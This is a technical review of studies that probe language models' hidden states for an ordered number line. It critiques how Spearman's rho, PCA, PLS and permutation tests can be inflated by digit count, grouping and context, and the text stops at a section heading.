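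| Equal groups | Rho, random inside | Rho, one point per group | Rho, reversed inside | Tau, random inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

With five groups, rho is 0.92 even if every comparison within a group is wrong. Tau is less inflated, but it is still 0.80 when the order within the groups is random.

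A model that registered only the number of digits could produce scores like these. In the bands used by AlQuabeh and colleagues, the digit count changes inside a band, at 100 or 1,000 for example. The full ranges 1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020 and 9,981 to 10,020 contain 140 numbers, of which 9 have one digit, 30 have two, 40 have three, 40 have four and 21 have five. An axis that ordered these numbers by digit count but otherwise at random would have an expected rho of 0.94, or 0.97 if all numbers with the same digit count shared a coordinate. If the axis also reflected the first digit, the expected rho would be 0.98.

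*Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (Tu, Li and Shepherd, 2024) describes the same effect in general terms. The paper was motivated by medical data such as repeated blood counts from the same patients, where two measures may be related across patients but not within a single patient. It shows that the overall rho is approximately a weighted sum of a rho between groups and a rho within groups. The between-group rho gets more weight when more of the variation in ranks lies between the groups, so it dominates when the groups are well separated. For five large, equal groups that don't overlap, the between-group weight is 0.96 and the within-group weight is 0.04, so order within the groups can hardly affect the total.

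### Comparing the score with digit count

One remedy is to calculate what digit count alone would score on the same sample and report it next to the model's rho. This baseline needs no model, only the list of numbers, and it depends heavily on how the researcher chose them:

| Numbers in the sample | Expected rho if only length is ordered |
|---|---|
| The 140 numbers in four bands | 0.94 |
| The 26 numbers, from 1 to 1,000, used by Cacioli | 0.89 |
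| Every whole number from 1 to 1,000 | 0.27 |

The last value is low because 900 of the 1,000 numbers have three digits, and digit count can't order numbers of the same length. A rho of 0.95 would rule out digit count as the whole explanation on this sample, but not on the four bands. However, an axis that used both length and first digit would score 0.99 on the full range, so a low digit-count baseline doesn't rule out other explanations based on the digits.

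Checking whether the axis correlates better with the numbers or with their digit counts favours digit count when tied values get average ranks. Suppose four large, equal groups of numbers each have a different length, and the axis puts the groups in order. Its rho with digit count is then 0.97, whatever the order within the groups. Its rho with the actual numbers is higher only if the rho within groups is above about 0.5. A model could therefore order numbers of the same length moderately well, and digit count would still appear to be the better description.

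Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, found this bias in simulated brain data, where they knew the true model. They compared several models of how the brain distinguishes images. Some only sorted the images into categories, so they predicted many ties. Two of these category models scored significantly higher than the true model with Spearman's rho, but the true model came first with a version of Kendall's tau that gives no credit for ties. Schütt and colleagues proposed averaging Spearman's rho over random tie-breaks as a faster alternative to tau. In the example with four groups, this lowers digit count's score to 0.94, and the actual numbers then score higher whenever there is any positive order within the groups.

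### Checking order within each length

A more direct remedy is to calculate rho separately for numbers of the same length. If the axis reflects only digit count, these scores should be around zero. The groups should be based on length rather than on the researcher's sampling bands, which can mix lengths. A band from 81 to 120, for example, has 19 two-digit numbers and 21 three-digit numbers, so an axis that sorted by length alone would have an expected rho of 0.75 within it.

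Scores for small groups are noisy. With 20 numbers in a group, the score has a standard deviation of 0.23 if the order is random, and averaging over five such groups reduces this to 0.10. Tu and colleagues pool the groups instead. They convert every value to its relative position within its group, from lowest to highest, and correlate these positions across the whole data set. Both methods should use the axis that produced the overall score, because fitting a new axis to each group would test whether each group has an ordered direction of its own.

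A model that has a number line can still score low within a group if the numbers are close together. The numbers from 981 to 1,020 differ by at most 4%. On a logarithmic axis they would span 0.017 units, compared with 1.3 units for the numbers from 1 to 20, so a little noise would be enough to scramble their order. A group of all the numbers from 100 to 999 gives a fairer test, because they all have three digits but vary in size almost tenfold.

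Another useful score is neighbouring-pair accuracy, the share of adjacent numbers in the sample that are in the right order on the axis. Chance is 50%. In the example with six numbers, three of the five neighbouring pairs are right, so the accuracy is 60%. The difference from rho is much larger with grouped numbers, such as 100 numbers in five groups of 20, again with the groups in order and random order inside. The four neighbouring pairs that cross from one group to the next are always right, but the other 95 are right only half the time on average. The expected accuracy is therefore 52%, although rho is 0.96.

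This measure can be too strict, however. Suppose an axis orders 100 numbers as 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on. Every number is only one place from where it belongs, and rho is 0.9994, but only 49 of the 99 neighbouring pairs are in the right order. The axis would order 40 and 45 correctly but not 41 and 42. It makes sense to report the accuracy for pairs at several distances, such as one, five and twenty places apart, to show how far apart two numbers must be before the axis orders them reliably.

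### Which labels to shuffle

A permutation test, which compares the observed score with the scores for shuffled labels, can't rule out digit count as the cause of a high score if the researcher shuffles the labels across all the numbers. For the 100 numbers in five groups, the shuffled scores would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, so a rho of 0.96 would easily pass the test even with no order inside the groups.

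If the labels are shuffled only within groups of the same length, the shuffled scores centre on 0.96 instead of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.004. An observed rho of 0.97 would then be significant, because only about one shuffle in a hundred would reach it, but it would correspond to a rho of just 0.25 within the groups. So a study should report the within-group score as well as the test result, since even a weak ordering can have a very small p-value.

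Permutation tests also don't show whether another sample of numbers would give a similar score. Schütt and colleagues simulated experiments in which both the people and the images they saw were random samples. Statistical tests that allowed only for differences between people gave false positives in up to 60% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. A study of number lines has a similar problem when it repeats its prompts many times with the same numbers. Its error bars may be small, but they reflect only the variation between prompts. A researcher can estimate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of numbers by resampling the numbers.

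### Why pairwise distances need a Mantel test

Some studies use rho without projecting hidden states onto an axis. In representational similarity analysis, for example, researchers measure the distance between every pair of hidden states, then use rho to compare these distances with the ones a theory predicts. Cacioli did this with 26 numbers, which form 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 pairs.

An ordinary significance test would treat the 325 distances as independent observations, but there are only 26 hidden states, and each affects 25 distances. Suppose the hidden state of 1,000 is far from all the others, which are equally close together, and the theory also predicts a single outlier at 1,000. The two tables then agree perfectly, with 25 large distances in the same places. An ordinary test would count these as 25 separate successes, but there is only one, and an outlier picked at random would match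 with a probability of 1 in 26, or about 4%.

The Mantel test solves this problem by shuffling the numbers instead of the distances. For each shuffle, it reassigns the 26 labels in one of the two tables, which moves whole rows and columns together, and then recalculates the correlation. The p-value is the share of shuffles that match or exceed the observed correlation. In the example with one outlier, it would be about 4%, as it should. Cacioli used 10,000 shuffles per test. The method needs a reasonable number of items, because six items have only 720 possible orders. Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 20.

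The Mantel test shuffles labels freely, so a table of distances that reflected only digit count could pass it too. The test also cannot show which of two theories fits better. Nili and colleagues point out that shuffling simulates the case where the tables are unrelated, whereas comparing two theories requires simulating the case where both fit equally well. They suggest resampling the items to do this.

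Cacioli separated the effect of digit count from that of size by estimating how much of the variation in the distances each explained. Differences in the logarithm of the numbers accounted for 55–63%, and differences in digit count for 8–15%. This is better evidence against a pure length effect than a high pooled rho, but the distances are computed across all 4,096 dimensions, so the result doesn't show that numbers of the same length are in order along any one axis.

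## The 2025 experiment on groups of numbers in six models

AlQuabeh and colleagues published their study of number lines in February 2025. (It is also known as AlquBoj et al. because its first author is listed as H. V. AlquBoj, a blend of the names of Hilal AlQuabeh and Velibor Bojkovic.) They had six language models repeat numbers, and in five of them the numbers fell close to numerical order along PC1. However, strings of random letters also scored high in some of these models, and an axis that sorted numbers only by length could have scored about as well as most of the models.

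### How the experiment worked

AlQuabeh and colleagues took numbers from the range 1 to 20 and from bands of 40 around larger powers of ten, such as 81 to 120, drawing equally many at random from each band. Their paper doesn't give the number of bands or the number of draws from each, and both affect how impressive a given score is.

Each prompt had three randomly chosen numbers with their copies, followed by the number of interest. For 112, it might read "14=14, 97=97, 1003=1003, 112=". The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign, when the model has read 112 and is about to repeat it. Every prompt ends with the same token, so differences between the hidden states must come from the earlier text. The position of the last equals sign is also a poor guide to the final number's length, because it depends on the length of the random examples too.

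The experiment included only numbers that the model repeated correctly. This confirms that the model could retrieve the number, but not that the hidden state at the equals sign contained all of it. Llama-2 writes 112 one digit at a time, so at the equals sign it has to produce only the first 1. It can retrieve the other digits from the prompt later.

To check whether the axis was only tracking length, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with strings of random letters whose lengths matched the tokenized numbers. PLS needs a target value for each string, so they gave every letter a fixed random value and read the string as a number in base 26. If q, z and k stand for 3, 17 and 8, then "qzk" is 3 × 26² + 17 × 26 + 8 = 2,478. No two-letter string has a value above 675, so longer strings nearly always have larger values. The models had no access to the letter values, so a high score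 for letters means that the axis tracks length, unless the score comes from chance or overfitting.

The six models were three of Meta's Llama models, Mistral-7B, OpenAI's GPT-2 Large and EleutherAI's Pythia-2.8B. The largest has 8 billion parameters. The researchers chose layers separately for numbers and letters, using explained variance for PCA and R² for PLS. As a result, the two scores come from different layers in 11 of the 12 comparisons between numbers and letters. With PLS, the layers are often far apart. In Pythia, for example, the researchers scored numbers at layer 1 and letters at layer 20.

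The paper doesn't mention testing PLS on held-out numbers. Its PLS scores may therefore come from the same numbers used to fit the axis, in which case overfitting would have raised the scores.

### Order scores for numbers and letters

These are the values of rho that AlQuabeh and colleagues reported:

| Model | PCA, numbers | PCA, letters | PLS, numbers | PLS, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
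| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The scores varied little between runs. The researchers also varied the sample size and the number of examples in the prompt, and the results for numbers were more stable than those for letters.

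With PCA, rho was higher for numbers than for letters in five of the six models, and far higher in GPT-2 Large. With PLS, the difference almost disappeared. Average rho was 0.90 for numbers and 0.89 for letters, and rho was higher for numbers in three models, higher for letters in two, and tied in one. AlQuabeh and colleagues write that rho is consistently higher for numbers, but their PLS results don't support this.

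In Pythia and Mistral, PC1 ordered even the letter strings well, with a rho of 0.89. Only length could order these strings, so length may also account for much of the order in the two models' number lines. The low PCA scores for letters in the other models could mean that the hidden states barely encoded length, or that length lay on a later component because something else about the letters varied more. The PLS scores for letters are at least 0.81 in every model, which fits the second explanation, although overfitting could have raised them.

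The PCA scores rule out the possibility that the axis reflects only the token the model is about to write, which in Llama-2 and Mistral is the number's first digit. If an axis ordered all 140 numbers (1 to 20 and the bands around 100, 1,000 and 10,000) by first digit alone, a rough estimate puts the absolute value of rho at only about 0.08, because 9 would tie with 9,999 and 1 with 10,000. The two models scored 0.97 and 0.96, so PC1 has to reflect something more than the first digit, though this could still be length.

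### Explained variance and R²

Two other measures separated numbers from letters in every model:

| Model | Explained variance, numbers | Explained variance, letters | R², numbers | R², letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
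| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

PC1 explained 1.5 to 2.5 times as much of the variance for numbers as for letters. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that numbers naturally fall along something like a number line and random letters don't. The differences are consistent, but the experiment's design could have produced at least part of them.

The R² comparison is uneven because the target values for letters are harder to predict. Numbers in the same band differ very little compared with the distances between bands. In the band around 10,000, for example, no two numbers differ by more than 39. With four bands, predicting each number as its band's average would give an R² above 0.9999. But the values of four-letter strings run from 0 to 456,975, so a string's length only roughly predicts its value. For equal numbers of one-, two-, three- and four-letter strings, the best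 prediction from length alone would have an R² of about 0.69. An axis that tracked length equally well in both cases could therefore have a much higher R² for numbers. Five of the six letter scores lie between 0.44 and 0.46, which also suggests that they depend more on the targets than on the model.

Explained variance doesn't depend on the targets, but it depends on how varied the strings are. All 21 numbers from 10,000 to 10,020 begin with 100, whereas two random five-letter strings have a 1 in 17,576 chance of sharing their first three letters. The hidden states for numbers in a band are probably close together for this reason alone. More of the total variance then lies between bands, where a single direction can account for much of it.

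A stricter control would replace each digit with a fixed letter, so that 10,003 became something like "qzzzk". The letter strings would keep the lengths and repeated characters of the numbers but would no longer represent familiar quantities. If PC1 still explained much more of the variance for numbers than for the letter strings, the numbers' similarity as strings could not be the reason.

High explained variance also didn't guarantee a good order. Llama-3.1-8B had the second-highest value for numbers, 0.48, and by far the lowest PCA rho.

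### Comparing the scores with digit count

Since all the scores pool numbers from different bands, the natural comparison is with an axis that sorts by digit count and leaves numbers of the same length in random order. Its expected score depends on the missing number of bands. The table counts the range 1 to 20 as a band and uses every number in each band:

| Bands | Highest band | Expected rho from digit count | Models above it, PCA | Models above it, PLS |
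|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | around 1,000 | 0.90 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 4 | around 10,000 | 0.94 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 5 | around 100,000 | 0.96 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The researchers drew equally many numbers from each band, which raises these baselines slightly. So most of the models did better than digit count alone would predict with three bands, but almost none did with five. An axis that also reflected the first digit would score 0.98 on four bands, higher than any score in the study.

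A score below the baseline doesn't prove that a model registers only length, because a noisy axis that followed size could also have a rho of 0.94. Scores within each length could distinguish the two cases, but AlQuabeh and colleagues don't report any.

Cacioli tested related models for jumps between numbers of different lengths and found a large effect at most layers, so their hidden states do reflect digit count. But the numbers' size explained far more of the distances between hidden states than digit count did. In Llama-3-8B, 25 of the 26 numbers were single tokens, so token count can't have produced the pattern there. This indirect evidence makes it less likely that the 2025 results are entirely due to length, although Cacioli measured distances across all dimensions and used different prompts.

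### The low score in Llama-3.1-8B

AlQuabeh and colleagues don't specifically explain the PCA score of 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B. The score comes from layer 1, the earliest layer chosen for numbers in any model under PCA. The much higher PLS score, from layer 4, suggests that information about order was present there, even if it wasn't on PC1.

Layer 1 may still reflect individual tokens more than the number as a whole. Llama-3.1 splits 1,003 into 100 and 3, and 10,003 into 100 and 03, so both start with the same token as 100. An axis that ordered the numbers in four bands by their first token would have a rho of about 0.54, close to the observed score. Llama-3.2-1B splits numbers the same way and scored 0.93, but its result comes from layer 4. Calculating the PCA scores for Llama-3.1-8B at layers 2 to 6 would be a simple test of this.

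### Birth years and populations

In a second experiment, AlQuabeh and colleagues used numbers that didn't appear in the prompt. They collected about 1,000 entities from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and asked two of the models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries. They discarded answers that were wrong or not numerical. Then they recorded the hidden state at the question mark and fitted PLS models to predict the birth years or populations. Heinzerling and Inui had used much the same method, but took the hidden state at the end of the entity's name.

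| Model | Rho, birth year | Rho, population |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.03 | 0.62 |

The score of 0.84 is in one way better evidence of order than the scores for copied numbers, because the prompt doesn't contain the birth year. Nearly all celebrities also have a four-digit birth year, so the number of digits can't explain the result. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, also found birth years in models of this size. It fitted PLS with five components to hidden states from questions about which of two people was born first. R² for birth years was above 0.8 in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

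As in the first experiment, the paper doesn't mention held-out data. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) did use held-out data in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*. They fitted PLS on 1,000 entities for each property and tested it on 402 other people and 777 other places. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rho between predicted and true values was 0.82 across properties such as birth year, death year, area and population. This is good evidence that PLS can find a real order in these hidden states.

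It is less clear that the order is specifically by birth year. Takagi and colleagues found that PLS fitted to the year people started their careers predicted their birth years better than PLS fitted to the birth years themselves. They also measured the partial correlation between predicted and true birth years, which is what remains after accounting for the start of people's careers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked only somewhat above 0.3. The axis may therefore reflect the period a person belongs to more than the exact year of birth.

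AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute the score of 0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B to the earlier birth years, which show no clear structure in their plot. This describes where the order breaks down but doesn't explain why, and they didn't test it further. A few very early birth years could have distorted the axis. If 990 people were born evenly across the twentieth century and 10 around the year 0, the gap between the two groups would account for about 98% of the variance in birth years. The direction found by PLS would then mainly separate the 10 from everyone else, while rho depends almost entirely on the order of the other 990. Refitting without the earliest births would show whether this happened. Using the same people for both models would also help, because each model's wrong answers were removed separately, which may have left the smaller model with a different sample.

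AlQuabeh and colleagues suggest that models encode populations less systematically than birth years because populations change, sources disagree about them and texts often give rough figures. They didn't test this explanation either, and it doesn't fit the smaller model, which did far better on populations than on birth years.

Takagi and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B also count against it. When they fitted PLS to populations and scored it on new places, the correlation stayed above 0.7 even after they accounted for area. They chose the number of PLS components by goodness of fit, whereas a one-dimensional test uses only one. Heinzerling and Inui found that reaching 95% of the highest R² for a property generally took two to six components. The score of 0.63 may therefore reflect the limits of a single PLS component more than any lack of order in how the model represents populations.

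## Where the ordering holds and where it fails in later tests

Two studies from the summer of 2026 looked for a number line on PC1 in the same language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and got different results. One put the numbers from 1 to 100 into a fixed sentence and found them nearly in order. The other took numbers from ordinary web pages, grouped them by power of ten and found no clear order. The model therefore can't alone explain the difference. The other possible explanations are the range of numbers, the surrounding text, the grouping and the layer.

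### The numbers from 1 to 100 in one sentence

In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated why some vision-language models, which answer questions about images, count objects better than others. They had seven models count the objects in synthetic images. They then gave the language part of each model the sentence "The number is n." for every n from 1 to 100, recorded one hidden state per sentence at layer 12, and ran PCA on the 100 states.

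| Language part | Rho on PC1 | PC1's share of variance | Counting accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.94 | 27% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 35% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 | 30% | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.90 | 39% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.81 | 43% | 16% |
| CLIP text model | 0.61 | 33% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.49 | 94% | 27% |

Rho averaged 0.92 for the four models that counted well and 0.64 for the three that counted badly. But within each group, the model with the highest rho had the lowest accuracy (Qwen2-7B among the good counters and Qwen2.5-0.5B among the bad ones).

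These scores are harder to explain by digit count than those of AlQuabeh and colleagues, who sampled numbers in bands. An axis that sorted the numbers from 1 to 100 by digit count alone would have an expected rho of 0.27, because 90 of them have two digits. Sorting by first digit alone, which would put 7 among the seventies, would give about 0.78. The four good counters scored higher than both. But an axis that sorted by digit count and then by first digit would score 0.99, so we can't tell from these results whether the models' axes place 41 before 47.

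The comparison between strong and weak models is also confounded, because they differ in size, family and the relative depth of layer 12. All four strong language parts are Qwen models with at least 4 billion parameters, while the weak ones are a much smaller Qwen model and two models from older families. Layer 12 is a third of the way through Qwen3-4B but is the last layer of CLIP's text model.

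In the oddest case, Vicuna-7B, the hidden states lie almost on a straight line, but the numbers are far from in order along it. Fu and colleagues don't explain this pattern. A few outliers could produce it, because their distance from the other hidden states would account for most of the variance.

### Numbers from web pages

Bassi and Tomar compared numbers with other ordered quantities that a model might track, such as how deeply brackets are nested or which column of a table a word is in. They averaged the hidden states for each label and ran PCA on the averages. For numbers, the label is the power of ten, from 0 to 8.

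For bracket depth and table columns, PC1 held more than 90% of the variance between averages in all three models. For numbers, it held 40–62%, it took four or five components to reach 90%, and the labels showed no clear order. Bassi and Tomar don't give a rank correlation for this result, but they do for a related test. An attention head multiplies each hidden state by a matrix specific to that head before comparing tokens, so they applied these matrices to the averages and ran PCA again. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that most rearranged the numbers had an absolute rho of at most 0.23, no better than nine labels in random order. The heads that most rearranged indentation levels in code had an absolute rho of at least 0.77.

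Their paper is not entirely consistent about PC1's share. A summary table gives a range of 37% to 95% across the layers of Qwen3-4B, so the averages for numbers may lie nearly on a straight line at some layer. That wouldn't establish that they are in order, because a large share on PC1 may mostly reflect the contrast between one label and all the others. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average for bracket depth 0 points in a direction of its own, and the averages for depths 2 to 10 are almost identical.

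Bassi and Tomar also used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. In the two Gemma models, they took the 20 features that varied most between labels and checked whether each one's average activation rose or fell steadily from label 0 to label 8. None did for numbers, compared with four or five for bracket depth. This doesn't rule out a number line, because a line can also be built from features that each respond to one stretch of it, such as one for tens and another for hundreds. The activations were also erratic, which is stronger evidence against a number line.

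The hidden states nevertheless contained information about the numbers' size. The linear probes' test R-squared of 0.54 to 0.69 implies a correlation of at least 0.73 between predicted and true labels, so an axis other than PC1 roughly sorts numbers from web pages by power of ten. But the probes may have picked up only length. For a positive whole number, the label is the digit count minus one, so a probe that only counted digits could get a perfect score.

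Most of this information lay in a few directions. In Gemma-2-2B, Bassi and Tomar replaced each hidden state's coordinates along the top three components with those of a number with a different label. The probe's R-squared fell from 0.51 to about −7.7, while the same replacement along three random directions lowered it by only 0.001. Numbers can therefore occupy a small, well-defined part of the space without being in order along its main axis.

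### One number line or many

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, used only the numbers 1 to 9 and varied the task. They put the numbers into sentences about quantities ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparisons, sums, products, neighbouring numbers and properties such as being prime. Each task had five sentences, with the numbers written both as digits and as words. They recorded the hidden state at the number, three quarters of the way through BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics.

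In Hu and colleagues' plots, the numbers kept a consistent sequence within each task. Numbers closer in value had more similar hidden states. The researchers didn't calculate a rho for the order, but they did measure whether the arrangement stayed the same from task to task. They used Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and rescales the nine points for one task to fit those for another as closely as possible, and measured the remaining mismatch. It averaged about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers. Even the shuffled points fitted fairly well, so the low mismatch means little by itself, but the increase after shuffling is evidence that the tasks share the numbers' relative positions.

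The tasks also occupied different parts of the space. In the mathematics model, the main components Hu and colleagues found for one task usually accounted for less than 20% of the variance in another. The highest overlap, 36–42%, was between sentences about the number before and sentences about the number after. The model could still use the same number line for every task, because the overlap covers everything that varies within a task, including the wording of the sentences. If number size accounted for 10% of the variance in each of two tasks, they could share the same size axis and still have an overlap below 20%.

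A direct test would fit an axis in one context and check whether it orders numbers in another. Yadav (2026) tried something close to this with eight contexts, such as populations, prices and distances, in *LLMs Counting Digits, Not Storing a Number Line*, an informal write-up of experiments on models from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Probes fitted in different contexts pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine of 0.12 to 0.25, where 1 would mean the same direction. The order still partly carried over, with a rho of 0.53 to 0.97 depending on the model and context.

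The second result is more informative because, with so many dimensions, two probes can point in different directions even if the underlying arrangement is the same. The number of dimensions can't explain a high rho in a new context in the same way, but digit count might, since Yadav attributes most of the order to it and it is the same in every context. So the evidence favours partly shared axes over a single universal line or a fully separate line for each task.

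### When another feature takes over PC1

A single number can keep PC1 from ordering a whole set. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the digits 0 to 9 one at a time, with no other text. The hidden state for 0 was far from the others, so PC1 mainly separated 0 from the rest. The order appeared on PC2, with a correlation of about 0.81. Singh checked the top three components, which makes a high correlation more likely by chance, but the best of three would average only about 0.44 for ten digits in random order. Singh suggests that 0 stands apart because people use it so differently from other digits. A study that scored only PC1, or that started at 1, would have reached a different conclusion.

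Singh also trained small transformers on a task where order was the only thing to learn. The task was to predict which of two made-up symbols came first in a hidden sequence, and the training data contained only neighbouring pairs. At the point where the models were most accurate on distant pairs, PC1 of the symbols' embeddings had a correlation of 0.96 with the hidden order for a sequence of 15 symbols.

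The explanation uses weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large weights. Suppose the model compares symbols by their position s = w · h along a fixed unit vector w, where h is a symbol's embedding, and needs a gap of at least γ between neighbours:

sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ.

The squared length of each embedding splits into two parts,

‖hᵢ‖² = sᵢ² + ‖the part of hᵢ at right angles to w‖².

Only s affects the comparison. The other part just adds length, so the embeddings with the smallest total squared length have none of it, and all the symbols lie on one line in the right order. The small models formed this line only with weight decay, and even then only temporarily. Both the order and the accuracy on distant pairs got worse as training continued.

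A language model needs to know more about a number token than its size. It has to predict that 7 may follow "Boeing 74" and that 911 often appears near "emergency", so the part of a number's representation at right angles to the size axis is also useful. Singh's argument therefore gives no reason to expect size to be the main direction of variation, even if the model represents size well.

The same problem appears on a larger scale with negative numbers. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem and colleagues (2025) tested seven embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a single vector, mainly for finding similar texts in search, and these companies provide only that vector. For the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, PC1 broadly followed numerical order in the three models the researchers plotted. When the researchers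 added the numbers from −1,000 to −1, PC1 showed little more than whether a number was positive or negative, and size moved to PC2.

The effect is easy to miss in a summary score. For numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, an axis that reflects only the sign has an R-squared of 0.75 with their values. Its expected rho is also 0.75 if the order within each sign is random. In six of the seven models, PC1's R-squared for such numbers was between 0.69 and 0.80, regardless of the number of decimal places. The sign alone could account for nearly all of these scores, though Davies and colleagues take them to indicate that PC1 holds most of the information about order.

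For positive decimals between 0 and 1, the results depended on the number of decimal places. PC1's highest R-squared was at least 0.83 in every model. As Davies and colleagues went from 1 decimal place to 20, the R-squared fell as low as 0.02 in one Voyage model and 0.04 in Google's, though it never dropped below 0.92 in another Voyage model. The extra digits make up most of a number's text but hardly change its value. A linear model could still recover the values with an R-squared of at least 0.95, so here too the information was present but often not on PC1.

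Davies and colleagues set a stricter standard than order. They argue that because numbers vary along a single dimension, PC1 should explain nearly all the variance, and they treat the rest as noise. PC1 never explained more than 40% for positive decimals. But a search engine has to distinguish 0.41 from 0.14 as strings, and a vector that represented both the string and the number's size would fail their test. PC1 also explains less of the variance as decimal places are added, partly because there are more numbers. Only 11 numbers from 0 to 1 have one decimal place, and PC1 tends to explain more of the variance when there are fewer points.

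### What could explain the disagreement

*Do Large Language Models Perceive Orderly Number Concepts as Humans?* (ICLR 2025) compared layers using a metric called orderliness, which describes how number embeddings are arranged in space. Orderliness was high in the early layers, then declined in two phases. An analysis of Llama 3.1 linked the decline to context being mixed in and to the model preparing to predict the next token. This makes sense for a hidden state at the number itself, because the next token after "The number is 47" is probably a full stop, whatever the number.

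Singh, by contrast, found that the order of the digits was about equally strong at all depths. But those digits had no context to mix in, so the two results are compatible. Hu and colleagues saw the arrangement in both middle and late layers, so the order may weaken without disappearing. The best layer probably also depends on the token. AlQuabeh and colleagues recorded the hidden state at an equals sign, which has no information about the number until attention brings it in.

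The direct comparisons between number ranges come from embedding models. Davies and colleagues repeated their plots for random samples from ranges up to 10 million, and at large magnitudes neither PC1 nor PC2 represented size. Digit count can't explain the difference from the range up to 1,000, because about 90% of the numbers in both ranges have the maximum number of digits.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend with a different test in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*. They gave 13 embedding models questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, and checked whether the question's vector was closer to an answer with 20% than to one with 5%. Average accuracy fell from 55.9% for one-digit numbers to 52.5% for two digits, 50.6% for three and 50.0% for four, the same as guessing. A model could fail this test and still have a number line, because the test measures whether similarity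 between vectors reflects a numerical condition, not whether the numbers are in order along an axis.

The difference in range might be enough to explain the two results for Qwen3-4B. The numbers from 1 to 100 cover only two of Bassi and Tomar's nine labels, plus one number from a third. Small numbers could be in order within those two labels even if the averages for thousands, millions and hundreds of millions are scattered. None of these studies compared individual values with power-of-ten groups on the same hidden states, so the effect of grouping is unknown.

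The choice of token could also matter. Qwen3 and Gemma-2 split numbers into digits, and Bassi and Tomar don't specify which digit's hidden state they used. If their averages include early digits, they mix hidden states that contain the number's size with ones that can't contain it.

Natural text is probably the most important difference and the least directly tested. In web pages, the topic varies with the size of the number. Many four-digit numbers are years, while numbers in the millions are more often populations or sums of money. Averaging over many sentences should make order easier to find, but each label's average also reflects its typical subject, however many sentences are collected. Placing every number in the same fixed sentence avoids this problem.

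Deng and colleagues tested the effect of context in two ways. First, they put every number from 1 to 1,000 into a sentence about a shareholder and compared the vectors of neighbouring numbers, using an embedding model built on Qwen3. The vectors were nearly identical, and much more similar than when the numbers stood alone. But the shared sentence makes all the vectors more alike, and centring would remove what they share, so this result doesn't show that the order was lost. The second test is more convincing, because accuracy generally rose when they cut the financial context from the questions and answers, so that the models only had to match "Which number is above 200?" with 220 or 180.

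Besides their handwritten sentences, Hu and colleagues collected 450 Wikipedia passages containing the numbers 1 to 9, and made 900 more by inserting numbers at random into other Wikipedia text. They ran PCA on the hidden states from all of these and the handwritten sentences together, and saw a stable order in the plot, although two components captured only a limited part of the variance. This suggests that small numbers keep their order in natural text. But because they pooled the handwritten sentences with the Wikipedia passages and gave no rho, we can't tell how much of the order came from the handwritten ones.

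The random insertions would be especially useful for separating the effects of context, because they vary like natural text but their topics have no connection with the number. One could give Qwen3-4B the numbers from 1 to 100 in Fu and colleagues' sentence, in random passages, and in passages where people actually wrote them, and score each set separately at the same layer and token. If rho fell only in the last set, the cause would be the link between size and topic. If it also fell in the random passages, varied context would be enough to stop PC1 from tracking size.

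## Even or compressed spacing along the axis

Spearman's rho measures only order, so even a rho of 1 doesn't show whether the gap from 100 to 1,000 along an axis is ten times as wide as the gap from 10 to 100 or the same width. AlQuabeh and colleagues therefore added a measure of spacing, the scaling rate index, and concluded that language models compress large numbers much as people are thought to. This conflicts less than it seems to with an earlier study's conclusion that models encode numbers linearly, because that study's result was about the logarithms of numbers.

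### How the scaling rate index works

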